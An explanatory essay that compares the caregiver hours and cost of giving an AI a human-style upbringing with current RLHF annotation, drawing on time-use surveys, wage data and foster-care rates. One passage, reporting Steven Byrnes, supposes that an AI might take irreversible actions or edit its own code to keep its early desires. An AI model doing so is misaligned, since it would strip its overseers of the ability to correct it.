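# What it would cost to give an AI a human-scale upbringing, compared with the human feedback AI developers buy now

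## The proposal to raise an AI, and how AI systems are taught now

Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as its developers intend. Companies now do most of it late in a system's training. A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous body of writing. People or other AI models then judge samples of its output, and further training makes the model more likely to give the answers they prefer. Some researchers have proposed a method closer to how humans acquire values. They would build an AI with social instincts (innate drives such as compassion or the wish to be liked) and then give it an upbringing, years of interaction with caregivers through which it would acquire skills, norms and attachments.

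An upbringing takes a great deal of human time, and so does alignment feedback, the general name for the judgments that developers now collect. Which requires more depends on what people must do for each, and on whether one counts their hours, their pay or the number of years it takes.

### Turing's child machine

The idea is about as old as the computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked how one might program a machine to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He guessed that the program would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that some sixty workers could finish the job in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". His arithmetic is right if everyone works every day of the year (60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits = 1.095 billion digits). At 250 working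 days a year, the same team would need about 67 years.

In 1950, Turing thought that spending 3,000 worker-years programming an adult mind by hand would be too slow, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and educating it. He said an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped the state at birth was simple, like a new notebook with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that a programmer could write it easily. He assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. He gave no figure, but a full-time teacher who stayed for twenty years would put in 20 worker-years, 1/150 of the work of programming the adult mind.

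Turing did not expect a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, change the design and teach the next. At 20 worker-years per pupil, 150 failed pupils would take 3,000 worker-years, as much work as he estimated for programming the adult mind directly. Programming is also easier to divide among workers. By his arithmetic, 600 programmers might write the adult mind in five years, but 20 teachers working at once cannot give a child 20 years of schooling in one year.

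Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, connect the child machine to "model raising", a recent proposal by Aydin and colleagues for language models. Developers would put values into the training text from the first word, write the text as first-person experience, include social interaction and arrange it in a graded order. This is raising in a thin sense, since the developers rewrite the curriculum and nobody has to spend ten years with the model. The proposals that do call for caregivers come mostly from people who want to copy more of the brain. *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes an AI modeled on the brain throughout and brought up much as a child is, in a caring environment.

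### Instincts plus experience

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has worked out one such proposal in detail. He writes about brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that has the full range of human intellectual abilities and is built on the brain's learning principles. His *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* treats the brain as running a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it. A model-based system also learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to predict what an action would bring about. In humans, innate drives supply the reward, so pain counts as bad and eating when hungry counts as good.

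*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, explains the mechanism in plain terms. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem (mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum) produces little of use at first and learns continuously. The steering subsystem (mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem) is largely fixed by evolution and issues the rewards. Its fixed circuits have to respond to things that did not exist when they evolved. A scientist who blunders in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed, for example, even though the hypothalamus has no concept of a colleague. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do, and so connect learned concepts to innate reactions. A baby laughs when tickled because innate circuits detect slight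 danger in a safe setting. A Thought Assessor learns which situations come before the laughter, and over the years the triggers expand from peekaboo to jokes.

On this theory, instinct and experience play different roles, and neither can replace the other. Byrnes says, in a summary he admits is oversimplified, that suitable social instincts plus suitable life experience yields an AGI with prosocial values. Programmers would write the instincts into the reward function, the part of the code that determines what counts as good. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he picks out two drives worth adapting. "Sympathy Reward" makes a friend's pleasure rewarding and a friend's distress unpleasant, and "Approval Reward" makes other people's approval rewarding and their disapproval unpleasant. He would leave out the drives behind schadenfreude and picking fights. He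 also warns against simply copying human drives, because they have always operated in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, and might produce different behavior under other conditions.

In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017), Jilk, Herd and colleagues suggest raising an AI in a loving human family, but only after its builders have reverse-engineered human social instincts and installed them. They argue that drives that promote social interaction may be essential to the growth of the AI's intelligence as well as to its friendliness. Byrnes agrees that the instincts should come first. He thinks a loving family would probably work as the life-experience half of his sum, but doubts that it is necessary or practical, partly because a fast AI would spend most of its training waiting for slow humans.

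All of this concerns a kind of machine that does not exist. Byrnes expects general intelligence to come from brain-like designs rather than larger language models. The Asterisk essay acknowledges that his theory has little to offer AI safety if he is wrong about that, and that he has not fully worked out how particular circuits produce particular social instincts.

### Why upbringing alone is not enough

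Newcomers to the subject often propose raising an AI in a loving family without giving it a child's instincts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this mistake the detached lever fallacy, after a science-fiction story in which a crew captures an alien ship that can dematerialize and takes its control lever to use on their own ship. He argued that kind parenting likewise works through machinery in the child that evolution took millions of years to build, and that it would have nothing to act on in an AI without that machinery.

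He supports this with a point from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also sense the cold and respond by growing fur. An AI that becomes kind when people treat it kindly would likewise be harder to build than one that is simply kind. Yudkowsky does not deny that a grown AI would depend on its environment, but he holds that somebody has to design that dependence.

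The strong form of this argument is now dated, because language models learn many human responses from text without anyone programming each one. But they learn them by imitating a vast record of other people's lives, which is not much like being raised. Byrnes has a version of the objection that still holds, which is that events in a household teach a machine nothing until someone specifies how it turns them into rewards or errors. A program that learns only from games of chess will learn only chess, even in a loving home. A model trained purely to predict what people say next will learn when people tend to say they are hungry, which is different from learning to report its own hunger.

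Animal studies offer some evidence, of uneven quality. In the 1930s Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a chimpanzee, Gua, beside their infant son for nine months. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising another, Viki, as a human infant, and after speech therapy she could voice four words. Viki's case gives the objection little support, because later work with sign language indicated that a chimpanzee's vocal anatomy had limited her speech. Her small vocabulary is therefore weak evidence of how her upbringing affected her mind.

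Wolves make a better test, because researchers have given wolf and dog pups the same care. For *Comparing the tractability of young hand-raised wolves (Canis lupus) and dogs* (2020), handlers took pups from their mothers at four to six days old and assigned each to one caretaker, who spent 22 to 24 hours a day in close contact with it and carried it in a pouch to school, to work and on the bus. At that rate a pup would have had more than a thousand hours of human company by the age of eight weeks. In *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*, Gácsi, Győri and colleagues (2009) tested whether socialized wolves and dogs would choose the one of two objects that a person pointed at. The wolves took longer to make eye contact with the experimenter and struggled more with the handler, and the wolf pups bit the handler more. Still, according to *Differences in greeting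 behaviour towards humans with varying levels of familiarity* (2017), hand-rearing greatly reduces wolves' fear of people and leads them to accept people as social partners.

The example of the wolves supports the claim that upbringing has an effect, but only through the drives a learner already has. Wolves are social animals and have many such drives, so an AI with no social drives would be a worse candidate for a human upbringing than a wolf.

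Instincts without an upbringing also go wrong. Monkeys that grew up in isolation could not interact with other monkeys and mutilated their own young, according to a University of Rochester white paper (2025) that proposes raising AI in a social environment with language models as surrogate parents.

It is less clear how much childhood matters once the instincts are in place. Byrnes first suggests that its effects may fade, because an AI that keeps learning will settle into whatever habits suit its drives and surroundings, much as grown children who move to a distant city often drop their parents' ways. But he adds that people from very different cultures keep different ideas of a good life, and that an AI might take irreversible actions early on or edit its own code to preserve its childhood desires. If he is right, an upbringing matters most before the AI can do either.

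The cost of an upbringing therefore matters only if the AI already has working social instincts. Without them, no number of caregiver hours would produce the intended result.

### How developers teach AI systems now

Current methods require much less from the people who take part. As Drechsler and Plump note, language models first acquire their broad abilities. Developers then strengthen the desired behavior through training on example answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), AI feedback and related methods. RLHF works as follows.

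1. The developer gives the model a prompt, say a request for advice about a quarrel with a friend, and samples two or more answers.
2. An annotator, whom the developer or a contractor pays to compare, rate, correct or write examples, reads the answers and picks the better one.
3. The developer fits a reward model to many such choices. This is a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Fitting adjusts the network until the choices that annotators actually made come out as probable as possible.
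4. The developer trains the original model against the reward model. The model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because otherwise training tends to find strange answers that the reward model overrates.

Human judgment enters this loop only when annotators compare answers. Once the reward model exists, it can score millions of answers without further human input, so a little annotator time produces a lot of feedback. But each choice between two answers conveys at most one bit. Turing observed in 1950 that when a teacher uses only rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. RLHF works despite this limit because the model has already learned its language and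 most of its knowledge from text.

In AI feedback, an AI model replaces the human annotator, usually judging outputs against written principles. People still write the principles, but the number of judgments no longer depends on how many hours they can work.

### Four quantities to compare

Total hours are the simplest measure. For a child, the unit is the caregiver hour, which is one hour that one person spends caring for the child. Two parents present for an hour count as two caregiver hours. For current AI training, the unit is an hour of an annotator's work.

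The cost is the number of hours multiplied by the hourly wage. Parents, unlike annotators, are not paid, so their time has to be valued at its replacement cost, which is what it would cost to hire someone to provide the same care.

Elapsed time is the calendar time between the first hour and the last. Ten thousand hours of comparisons would take one annotator about five years of full-time work, or a thousand annotators ten hours. The elapsed time for ten thousand hours with a child can't be shortened this way, because the child has to sleep and much of what it learns each day builds on what it learned the day before. Live interaction, meaning back-and-forth contact with a person, is also limited to that person's speed.

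The kind of contact covers who is present, whether they respond to the learner in the moment and whether the same people come back. An annotator typically reads finished answers, makes a choice and moves on, and the model has no way to get an explanation. A caregiver answers a child directly and returns the next day remembering what happened. The senses involved may also matter. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests that people recognize one another as fellow humans partly through innate responses to faces, gaits, the sound of speech and soft touch. If an AI's social instincts relied on cues like these, comparisons of written answers would not trigger them, however many the developer bought.

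## How many hours of care a child receives in ten years

Ten years contain 87,600 hours, and somebody has to be responsible for the child for nearly all of them. Parents spend only a small part of that time feeding, playing with or reading to the child. The rest of the time they cook, watch television or sleep while the child is nearby, or they leave the child with a relative, a nursery or a school. For a typical American two-parent family, the total number of caregiver hours can be about 12,000 or nearly 50,000, depending on what counts as care.

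### Active care

The United States is a good place to count hours of care because its national time-use survey covers both supervisory and active care. For the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), telephone interviewers ask one person in each sampled household how long each activity lasted on the previous day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. Someone who did two things at once names the main one. About 6,100 people aged 15 or over took part in 2025. A government shutdown stopped the interviews for six weeks that autumn, so the bureau gave more weight to diaries from later in the quarter.

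Active care is the time in which looking after a child was the main activity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average hours per day parents spent caring for and helping household children* puts it at 2.53 hours a day for mothers with a child under 6 and 1.66 for fathers. Once the youngest child is between 6 and 12, mothers spend 1.44 hours and fathers 0.64. If a child lives with both parents for ten years and the parents match these averages throughout, the sum is:

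- Ages 0 to 5: (2.53 + 1.66) × 365 days × 6 years = 9,176 hours
- Ages 6 to 9: (1.44 + 0.64) × 365 days × 4 years = 3,037 hours
- Total: about 12,200 hours

This total is too high for a child with siblings, because the averages cover everything a parent does for all the children at home. Splitting the hours evenly between two children would give each 6,100, which is too low because a story read to both children reaches both of them. The averages for older children probably pull the total down slightly, because they include 11- and 12-year-olds, who need less care than a six-year-old.

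Physical care, such as washing, dressing and feeding, takes up about 5,200 of the 12,200 hours. Play takes another 2,800, help with education about 770 and reading only 400. The remaining 3,000 or so go to activities that the bureau's chart does not list separately. Parents talk to a child while they wash, dress and feed it, and many of the exchanges that teach a small child what pleases or annoys other people happen then. An AI without a body would not need the physical care itself, but it is hard to say how many of those 5,200 hours it could skip.

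### Supervisory care and the overlap between parents

After the diary, the interviewers ask respondents when they had a child under 13 in their care while doing something else. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calls this secondary childcare, which corresponds to supervisory care. Adults who lived with a child under 13 reported an average of 5.1 hours of it a day in 2025, including 1.9 hours during leisure and 1.2 during household chores. For those with a child under 6, the average was 4.2 hours a day on weekdays and 7.7 hours a day on weekends.

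Two adults who each provide 5.1 hours of supervisory care a day provide 10.2 hours between them, or about 37,200 hours over ten years. Adding active care brings the total to about 49,400 hours. The bureau counts an hour of simultaneous active and supervisory care as active care only, so no single parent's hour is counted twice, but an hour when both parents have the child in their care counts as two. For example, if a mother cooks and a father watches football for three hours while their daughter plays on the floor, each can truthfully report three hours with a child in their care. That makes six caregiver hours, although only three hours have passed and either parent could have gone out without leaving the girl unattended.

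The survey averages do not show how often both parents care for a child at the same time. A couple with a child under 6 would provide about 14.4 hours of active and supervisory care a day between them. The child would have a parent in charge for all of those hours if the parents never overlapped, and for a little over seven if they split the care evenly and always overlapped.

A child can also be "in your care" without being with you. Folbre and Yoon (2008), in *The Value of Unpaid Child Care in the United States in 2003*, checked who else was in the room during these hours. Among couples with a child under 6 and none over 12, a child was present only 68% of the time. At that rate, the child would be present for about 25,300 of the 37,200 supervisory hours and within call for the rest, such as asleep upstairs or in the garden. Folbre and Yoon also suspected that men were more likely than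 women to report children in their care when several other adults were around.

Housework complicates the count further, because a parent may clean the kitchen while supervising a child, and part of the cleaning is itself for the child. Folbre and Yoon left out supervisory time that coincided with housework and counted half of all housework as care for the children. In households where all the children were under 13, that gave 8.8 hours a day for women and 5.5 for men. A man and a woman at those averages would provide about 52,200 hours in ten years, close to the 49,400 from the 2025 figures. The agreement is partly luck, since the years and definitions differ, but a household total of around 50,000 waking hours does not seem to depend on one way of counting.

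Neither total covers the night. The 2025 survey counts supervisory care only while the adult is awake and between the time the first child gets up and the time the last one goes to bed. Folbre and Yoon object that this makes young children look less demanding than they are, because children under 3 sleep for about half the day and keep waking up. If one adult counted as on duty for every hour of the ten years, the total would be 87,600 hours.

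### One child's share

Household totals measure the care adults give, not the care each child receives. If an adult minds three children for an hour, the adult gives one hour of care, but each child receives an hour. Estimating how much adult time one child takes therefore requires a choice about how to divide that hour among the children.

Gautham and Folbre (2024), in *Parental Expenditures of Time and Money on Children in the U.S.*, estimated the time parents spend on children using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American families since 1968. In 2017 and 2019, its interviewers asked how many hours the respondent and any partner spent in a typical week "caring for or looking after children", and how many on housework and shopping. The sample included 5,798 families with a child under 18, of which 3,994 had two parents and 1,804 had one. It left out families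 with other adults at home, such as a grandparent, but represented about 77% of American families with children.

They worked in three steps:

1. They estimated how a family's weekly childcare and housework varied with its income, the number of children and the age of the youngest, allowing for region and for whether the family lived in a metropolitan area.
2. They divided the childcare among the children according to age, using the hours that families with only one child spend at each age. Suppose that parents spend 40 hours a week on an only child of 5 and 10 hours on an only child of 12. If a family with both spends 45 hours, the younger child is credited with 36 and the older with 9.
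3. They divided the housework equally among everyone in the family and added the child's share.

The table covers the younger of two children in a two-parent family. Middle income here means $63,800 to $115,800 a year in 2018 dollars. The first ten years include three years from each of the first three age bands and one year from the last.

| Age of child | Years counted | Low income (hours a week) | Middle income (hours a week) | High income (hours a week) |
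|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 3 | 76 | 68 | 58 |
| 3–5 | 3 | 68 | 59 | 49 |
| 6–8 | 3 | 56 | 46 | 39 |
| 9–11 | 1 | 48 | 43 | 35 |
| **Ten-year total (hours)** | 10 | **33,800** | **29,300** | **24,700** |

In the middle-income family, the child receives about 29,300 caregiver hours over ten years (52.14 weeks × (3 × 68 + 3 × 59 + 3 × 46 + 43)). That is nearly fifteen years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. More than 60% of the hours fall before the child's sixth birthday.

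People are worse at recalling a typical week than at describing yesterday, so the survey answers need checking. Gautham and Folbre compared them with time diaries from the same years. Women in families with children reported 48.7 hours of childcare a week, compared with 49.2 in the diaries. Men reported 23.2 hours, compared with 31.1 in the diaries, which suggests that the survey misses much of fathers' time, perhaps because nobody prompts them to mention hours when a child was merely in their care. Diaries of the child's day, which record how many parents were present, show about 80 hours of parental care a week for a newborn and 50 for a six-year-old, somewhat more than the middle-income figures.

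Including housework raises the estimate. In two-child families, each member's share of the parents' housework is about 7 hours a week, or roughly 3,650 hours over ten years. Without it, the middle-income total would be about 25,700 hours. The estimate is also missing some of the fathers' hours, which lowers it. If the shortfall is 8 hours a week and half of it belongs to each child, counting it would add about 2,100 hours. Making both corrections would lower the total to about 27,700 hours, a small change compared with the differences between families.

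A larger doubt is how to count care that siblings share. Gautham and Folbre compared two-parent families of different sizes and found that parents of two children spent about as much total time on childcare as parents of one. Dividing that time equally gave each of two siblings about 39 fewer hours a week than an only child. As they point out, minding two children may take no longer than minding one, so dividing the hours understates what each child receives. Since the total is about the same with one child or two, an only child gets nearly all the childcare time a household provides, which over ten years is closer to the 49,400 hours from the time-use survey than to 29,300. A project that placed one AI in each home, with no children there, would resemble that case.

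The income gap is easier to explain. Parents with high incomes provide about 9,100 fewer hours of care over the ten years than parents with low incomes, but they also buy more childcare. Across the sample, each extra $1,000 a year spent on childcare was associated with about 1.5 fewer hours a week of parents' own care. Families in which at least one adult had no job provided about 22 hours a week more than families in which all the adults worked full time, after allowing for income and spending on childcare. The range from 24,700 to 33,800 hours reflects who looks after the child more than how long the child has someone there. In these figures, an hour of reading aloud also counts the same as an hour of loosely supervising the child.

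### Relatives, paid carers and teachers

These totals cover only care by parents or by adults who live with the child. To see who else helps, Gautham and Folbre used main caregivers' reports of childcare arrangements over the previous four weeks for 5,708 children in sixth grade or below. Children of single parents spent 5.5 more hours a week with relatives than children in two-parent families did. In families with two children, single parents gave the younger child 7.4 fewer hours a week than couples did, so the extra time with relatives would make up about three-quarters of the difference. The comparison is rough because the reports count hours for each child, so an hour in which a grandmother minds two siblings is counted twice.

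A relative who looks after one child adds a full caregiver hour for every hour they spend with the child. Ten hours a week with a grandparent would add about 5,200 hours in ten years, which is substantial compared with 29,300.

Paid group care adds far fewer caregiver hours than the child spends in it, because the children share each adult's time. In a nursery with one adult for every five children, a child who attends for 40 hours a week receives the equivalent of 8 caregiver hours a week, or about 1,700 over four years. A child gets even less adult time per hour at school. If a teacher spends 1,000 hours a year with a class of 20, each child's share is 50 hours a year, or 250 over five years of school before the age of ten. The count excludes time with the other nineteen children, from whom the child has presumably learned a great deal in those 5,000 classroom hours.

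These examples use round numbers, and families vary too much to justify adding one typical figure to the parents' total. For most children in two-parent homes, that total probably leaves out a few thousand hours of care.

### Care among the Mbendjele BaYaka

A two-parent American household is an unusual place to raise a child by historical standards, and other societies spread the work over many more people. *Sensitive responsiveness and multiple caregiving networks among Mbendjele BaYaka hunter-gatherers* (Chaudhary, Salali and Swanepoel, 2023) measured care in a foraging society in the rainforest of the Republic of Congo. Chaudhary followed 18 children between birth and age 4 for 12 hours each, or 216 hours in all. He noted at intervals of less than a minute who was near the child, who was touching it and what they were doing, and who responded when it cried.

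The children were in physical contact or receiving care for most of the day. The University of Cambridge's *Hunter-gatherer approach to childcare suggests that the key to mother and child* gives about nine hours a day for infants. Elbein's *New study on hunter-gatherer moms suggests Western child care has a big* (2023) reports seven to nine daylight hours of close contact, much of it in a sling on someone's hip or back.

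Nine hours is more than twice the 4.2 hours of active care that two American parents give a child under 6, but the measures differ. A Mbendjele woman who digs yams with a baby on her back is in physical contact with it. An American diarist doing the same would list digging as her main activity, so the hours would count as supervisory care. Comparing all kinds of care closes the gap. A middle-income American child under 3 gets 68 hours a week from its parents, or 9.7 a day, including housework. The Mbendjele infants get as many hours within touching distance, and any supervision beyond that is extra.

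They also get those hours from more people. Mothers provided about 60% of the close care, fathers 6% and everyone else 36%, as Michigan Public (2023) reported. In a nine-hour day, that would be 5.4 hours from the mother, half an hour from the father and a little over three hours from others. People other than the mother provided about 40% of the care both for babies under 18 months and for children between 18 months and 4 years, according to the study's coauthor Gül Deniz Salali in SAPIENS's *To Raise Children, We Must First Raise Parents*. Most of these helpers were children. American surveys would miss their work because the time-use survey includes no respondents under 15 and the family survey covers only parents' hours.

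Each child had 15 to 20 caregivers in the broad sense, though many of them only kept watch. About eight people besides the parents gave hands-on care, according to *People likely aren't adapted to care for newborn babies alone* (Doucleff, 2023). Chaudhary and colleagues found that a few people supplied most of the care that did not come from the mother, and that these people directed most of their effort to that one child. Michigan Public reported that in about half of the longer bouts of crying, a helper other than the parents responded within 10 seconds.

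The Mbendjele observations cover only eighteen children in one population, so they can't establish what is normal for foragers or for humans in general. They also stop at age 4, so they give no ten-year total. Still, they suggest that a small child receives roughly eight to ten hours of care a day in two very different societies, and that the number of people who share those hours can vary a great deal. ACAMH's *Hunter gatherer childhoods may offer clues to improving education and wellbeing* reports that among the Efe of the Democratic Republic of Congo, infants have 14 caregivers a day besides their parents by the age of 18 weeks, and pass from one to another eight times an hour.

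### Why Ted Chiang's estimate is so much larger

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested a far higher number. The blog post *Raising Artificial Intelligences Like Children* quotes him as telling the psychologist Alison Gopnik, on the Human Centered podcast episode *Developing AI Like Raising Kids*, that it takes "several hundred thousand hours of effort to make a person". He was making an economic argument that every employee is the product of an enormous amount of labor that the employer never has to pay for.

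If "several hundred thousand" hours means at least 200,000, it is about seven times the middle-income estimate for ten years. Part of the difference is that Chiang had a working adult in mind, so his count runs past age ten. In Gautham and Folbre, middle-income care falls to 40 hours a week at ages 12 to 14 and 21 hours a week at ages 15 to 17. The total by the eighteenth birthday is about 43,300 hours, still less than a quarter of 200,000.

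The remaining hours must come from a broader definition of effort. One adult on call around the clock for eighteen years, asleep or awake, would put in 157,700 hours, and two would put in 315,400. The count could also include the full working hours of teachers and doctors, without dividing them by the number of children they serve, or the time parents spend earning money for food and rent. Any of these might be fair in an argument about what employers owe families, but several hundred thousand hours is much too high an estimate of the time people spend with a child, who has lived for only 157,700 hours by age eighteen.

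### Low, central and high estimates

The middle-income figure of 29,300 hours is the best one to compare with annotators' work because it covers both active and supervisory care, assigns the time to one child, and is broadly similar in weekly hours to diaries of children's days. The low estimate is more suitable for readers who think only direct attention teaches a child anything, and the high estimate for those considering an only child. All three estimates are for two-parent American families and exclude nights and care by relatives, paid carers and teachers.

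| Estimate | What it counts | Caregiver hours in ten years | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Active care by two parents, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics averages for 2025 | 12,200 | 3.3 |
| Central | Active and supervisory care plus a share of housework, for the younger of two children in a middle-income family, from Gautham and Folbre | 29,300 (24,700 with high income, 33,800 with low) | 8.0 |
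| High | Active and supervisory care by two parents, all credited to one child, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics averages for 2025 | 49,400 | 13.5 |

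## What it would cost to buy those hours

The central estimate of 29,300 caregiver hours would cost about half a million dollars at an American childcare worker's wage, and $2.6 million at $90 an hour, a rate for specialists who help train AI. Having someone on duty day and night would triple the hours. These prices cover one upbringing at human speed, and a developer would pay again for each repeat.

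### Two ways to value a parent's hour

Economists value unpaid care at its replacement cost, the price of hiring someone else, or at its opportunity cost, what the caregiver could have earned in that time. Opportunity cost therefore depends on who provides the care. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), American lawyers averaged $89.35 an hour in May 2025 and cashiers $15.95. If a lawyer and a cashier each spend an afternoon with a toddler, a babysitter would charge the same to replace either of them, but the lawyer gives up more than five times as much pay.

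Gautham and Folbre based their main estimates on replacement cost, pricing each hour at the minimum wage in the family's state. For the younger of two children in a middle-income family, the parents' unpaid time comes to $29,718 a year at ages 0 to 2, $24,271 at ages 3 to 5, $18,964 at ages 6 to 8 and $19,250 at ages 9 to 11, all in 2018 dollars. The first ten years therefore cost about $238,000, counting three years at each of the first three rates and one year at the fourth.

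That is $8.13 an hour, less than the sample's average state minimum wage of $9.70. This is probably because the estimates describe a family in the South, where many states use the federal minimum of $7.25. At $9.70 an hour, the ten-year total would be about $284,000.

Gautham and Folbre call the minimum wage a lower bound, and they compared it with a price inferred from families' childcare spending and hours of care. For each extra $1,000 families spent on childcare, parents provided about 1.5 fewer hours of care a week, or about 80 fewer a year. If every paid hour replaced one parental hour, families were paying about $12.60 an hour. This estimate depends heavily on which families are included. Among those that spent no more than $5,000 a year, each extra $1,000 was associated with 5.2 fewer hours a week, which implies less than $4 an hour.

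Valuing the hours at their opportunity cost gives a much higher figure. Gautham and Folbre valued parents' time at their actual wages if they had jobs, and otherwise at wages predicted from their age, education and other characteristics. This raised the yearly value of unpaid work in a middle-income family with two children from $27,124 to $57,125. The same ratio would raise the ten-year total from $238,000 to about $500,000.

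*The Underestimated "Price of Parenting"* (Folbre, 2025) estimates that one child costs its parents more than $600,000 from birth to age 18. This larger figure covers eight more years and adds parents' spending on food, housing and other goods to the replacement cost of their time, but leaves out forgone earnings. An AI would not need most of those goods, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of raising one.

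Replacement cost is the better measure for a developer that has to hire caregivers. Opportunity cost would matter if the developer had its own engineers raise the AI, because it would lose whatever they would otherwise have built.

### Hiring caregivers by the hour

Few developers could staff a ten-year project at $8.13 an hour. American childcare workers earned a median of $16.82 an hour in 2025, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*. The lowest-paid tenth earned $11.66 or less, and the highest-paid tenth earned $22.12 or more. At the median wage, 29,300 hours would cost about $493,000.

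An employer also pays for insurance, paid leave and payroll taxes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) puts wages in private service jobs at $18.15 per hour worked and the full cost at $23.63, which is 30% more. Adding 30% to the childcare wage gives $21.90 an hour, or about $642,000 for the central estimate.

Neither of these government surveys covers people who work in private households, so both omit nannies, whose work is closest to what a developer would be buying.

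Better-qualified caregivers would cost more. Preschool teachers averaged $20.69 an hour in May 2025, not much more than childcare workers. But schoolteachers cost their employers $79.01 per hour worked in March 2026, including $51.73 in wages, so 29,300 hours would come to $2.3 million. That total may be too high for a year-round job, since teachers' pay covers a short working year. The average elementary teacher earns $72,650 a year, which would be about $40 an hour if spread over 1,800 hours. With benefits in the same proportion, the total would fall to about $1.8 million.

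The specialist rate of $90 an hour is the average that Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI work, advertises for its contractors. At that rate, the hours would cost $2.64 million. Expertise in children is cheaper: clinical and counseling psychologists earned an average of $54.21 an hour, which would come to $1.6 million before benefits.

These calculations charge the full wage for supervisory care as well as active care, but economists often value supervisory hours at less. Revaluing Care's *The Temporal Constraints of Child Care* (2015) values them at the federal minimum wage, which is less than many babysitters earn. The high estimate of 49,400 hours consists of 12,200 hours of active care and 37,200 of supervision. At a preschool teacher's wage for active care and $7.25 an hour for supervision, those hours would cost $522,000, compared with $831,000 if every hour cost $16.82.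 To get this discount, a developer would have to give its staff other useful work to do during supervisory hours, as parents have, because it could not just pay them less whenever the AI was playing alone.

### Keeping someone on duty day and night

Parents cover the nights by sleeping in the same house, but an employer that wanted someone on duty for all 87,660 hours of the ten years (counting leap days) would need staff working in shifts.

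Prison and jail planners have a standard method for the same problem. The Office of Justice Programs' *Staffing Analysis Workbook for Jails* starts from net annual work hours, the time an employee is available after leave, sickness and training. A full-time employee is nominally paid for 2,080 hours a year. If seven weeks go to holidays, illness and training, 1,800 remain. Staffing a post around the clock takes 8,766 hours a year, so each post needs about five employees (8,766 / 1,800 ≈ 4.9).

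Five employees may be slightly too few to cover all 24 hours. *Staffing Models for Modern Jails*, by CGL Companies, a consultancy that works on detention facilities, gives an example in which one eight-hour post needs 1.9 employees, so three such shifts would need 5.7.

At $21.90 an hour, staffing one post around the clock for ten years would cost about $1.9 million. The central estimate of 29,300 hours would take only 1.6 employees. A developer could also pause the AI at night, which is not possible with a child. With a pause of ten hours in every 24, the round-the-clock post would need three employees and cost about $1.1 million.

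| Hourly rate | 12,200 hours (active care) | 29,300 hours (central estimate) | 49,400 hours (only child) | 87,660 hours (day and night) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare worker, wage only ($16.82) | $205,000 | $493,000 | $831,000 | $1.47 million |
| Childcare worker with benefits ($21.90) | $267,000 | $642,000 | $1.08 million | $1.92 million |
| Schoolteacher with benefits ($79.01) | $964,000 | $2.31 million | $3.90 million | $6.93 million |
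| Specialist ($90) | $1.10 million | $2.64 million | $4.45 million | $7.89 million |

The table uses 2025 and 2026 pay throughout, with no allowance for raises over the ten years.

### What governments pay for full-time care

Governments already buy round-the-clock care for children who cannot live with their parents, and the prices they pay are a check on these sums. Folbre's *What Care Produces* calls this approach output valuation. It uses the price of a comparable service, which covers the building, the management and the provider's profit, instead of pricing a parent's hours. Folbre suggests foster care as one comparison.

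In England, the National Audit Office's *Managing children's residential care* (2025) found that local authorities spent an average of £318,400 per child in a children's home in 2023–24, eight times the cost of a foster place. The State of Oregon's *BRS Rates Table* (2025) lists daily rates for children who need behavioral treatment, in residential centers and with families. For Texas, TACFS (2023), an association of care providers, lists daily rates that the state derived from a model of care costs.

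| Type of care | Published price | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, basic foster care | $83.29 a day | $304,000 |
| Texas, basic residential care | $270.80 a day | $989,000 |
| Oregon, treatment in a family | $327.40 to $376.98 a day | $1.20 to $1.38 million |
| Oregon, residential treatment | $385.04 to $399.49 a day | $1.41 to $1.46 million |
| England, foster place | about £39,800 a year | £398,000 |
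| England, children's home | £318,400 a year | £3.18 million |

The estimate of $1.9 million for a round-the-clock post is between the American residential prices and the English one, which is about $4.1 million at $1.30 to the pound. It should be higher than the American prices, because staff in a residential center look after several children at once, while a developer with one AI would pay for the whole post.

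The English price reflects an unusual market as well as the cost of labor. Many of the children have complex needs, and local authorities compete for scarce places. According to the National Audit Office, the 15 largest private providers made average profits of 22.6% on children's homes between 2016 and 2020. Spending per child, adjusted for inflation, rose by a third in the four years to 2023–24.

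Official rates can also be far below cost. Texas DFPS's *24-Hour Residential Child Care Rates*, the state's older payment schedule, still offered $52.65 a day from September 2025 for children at the basic level in residential care. That is a fifth of the modeled rate for a basic residential operation.

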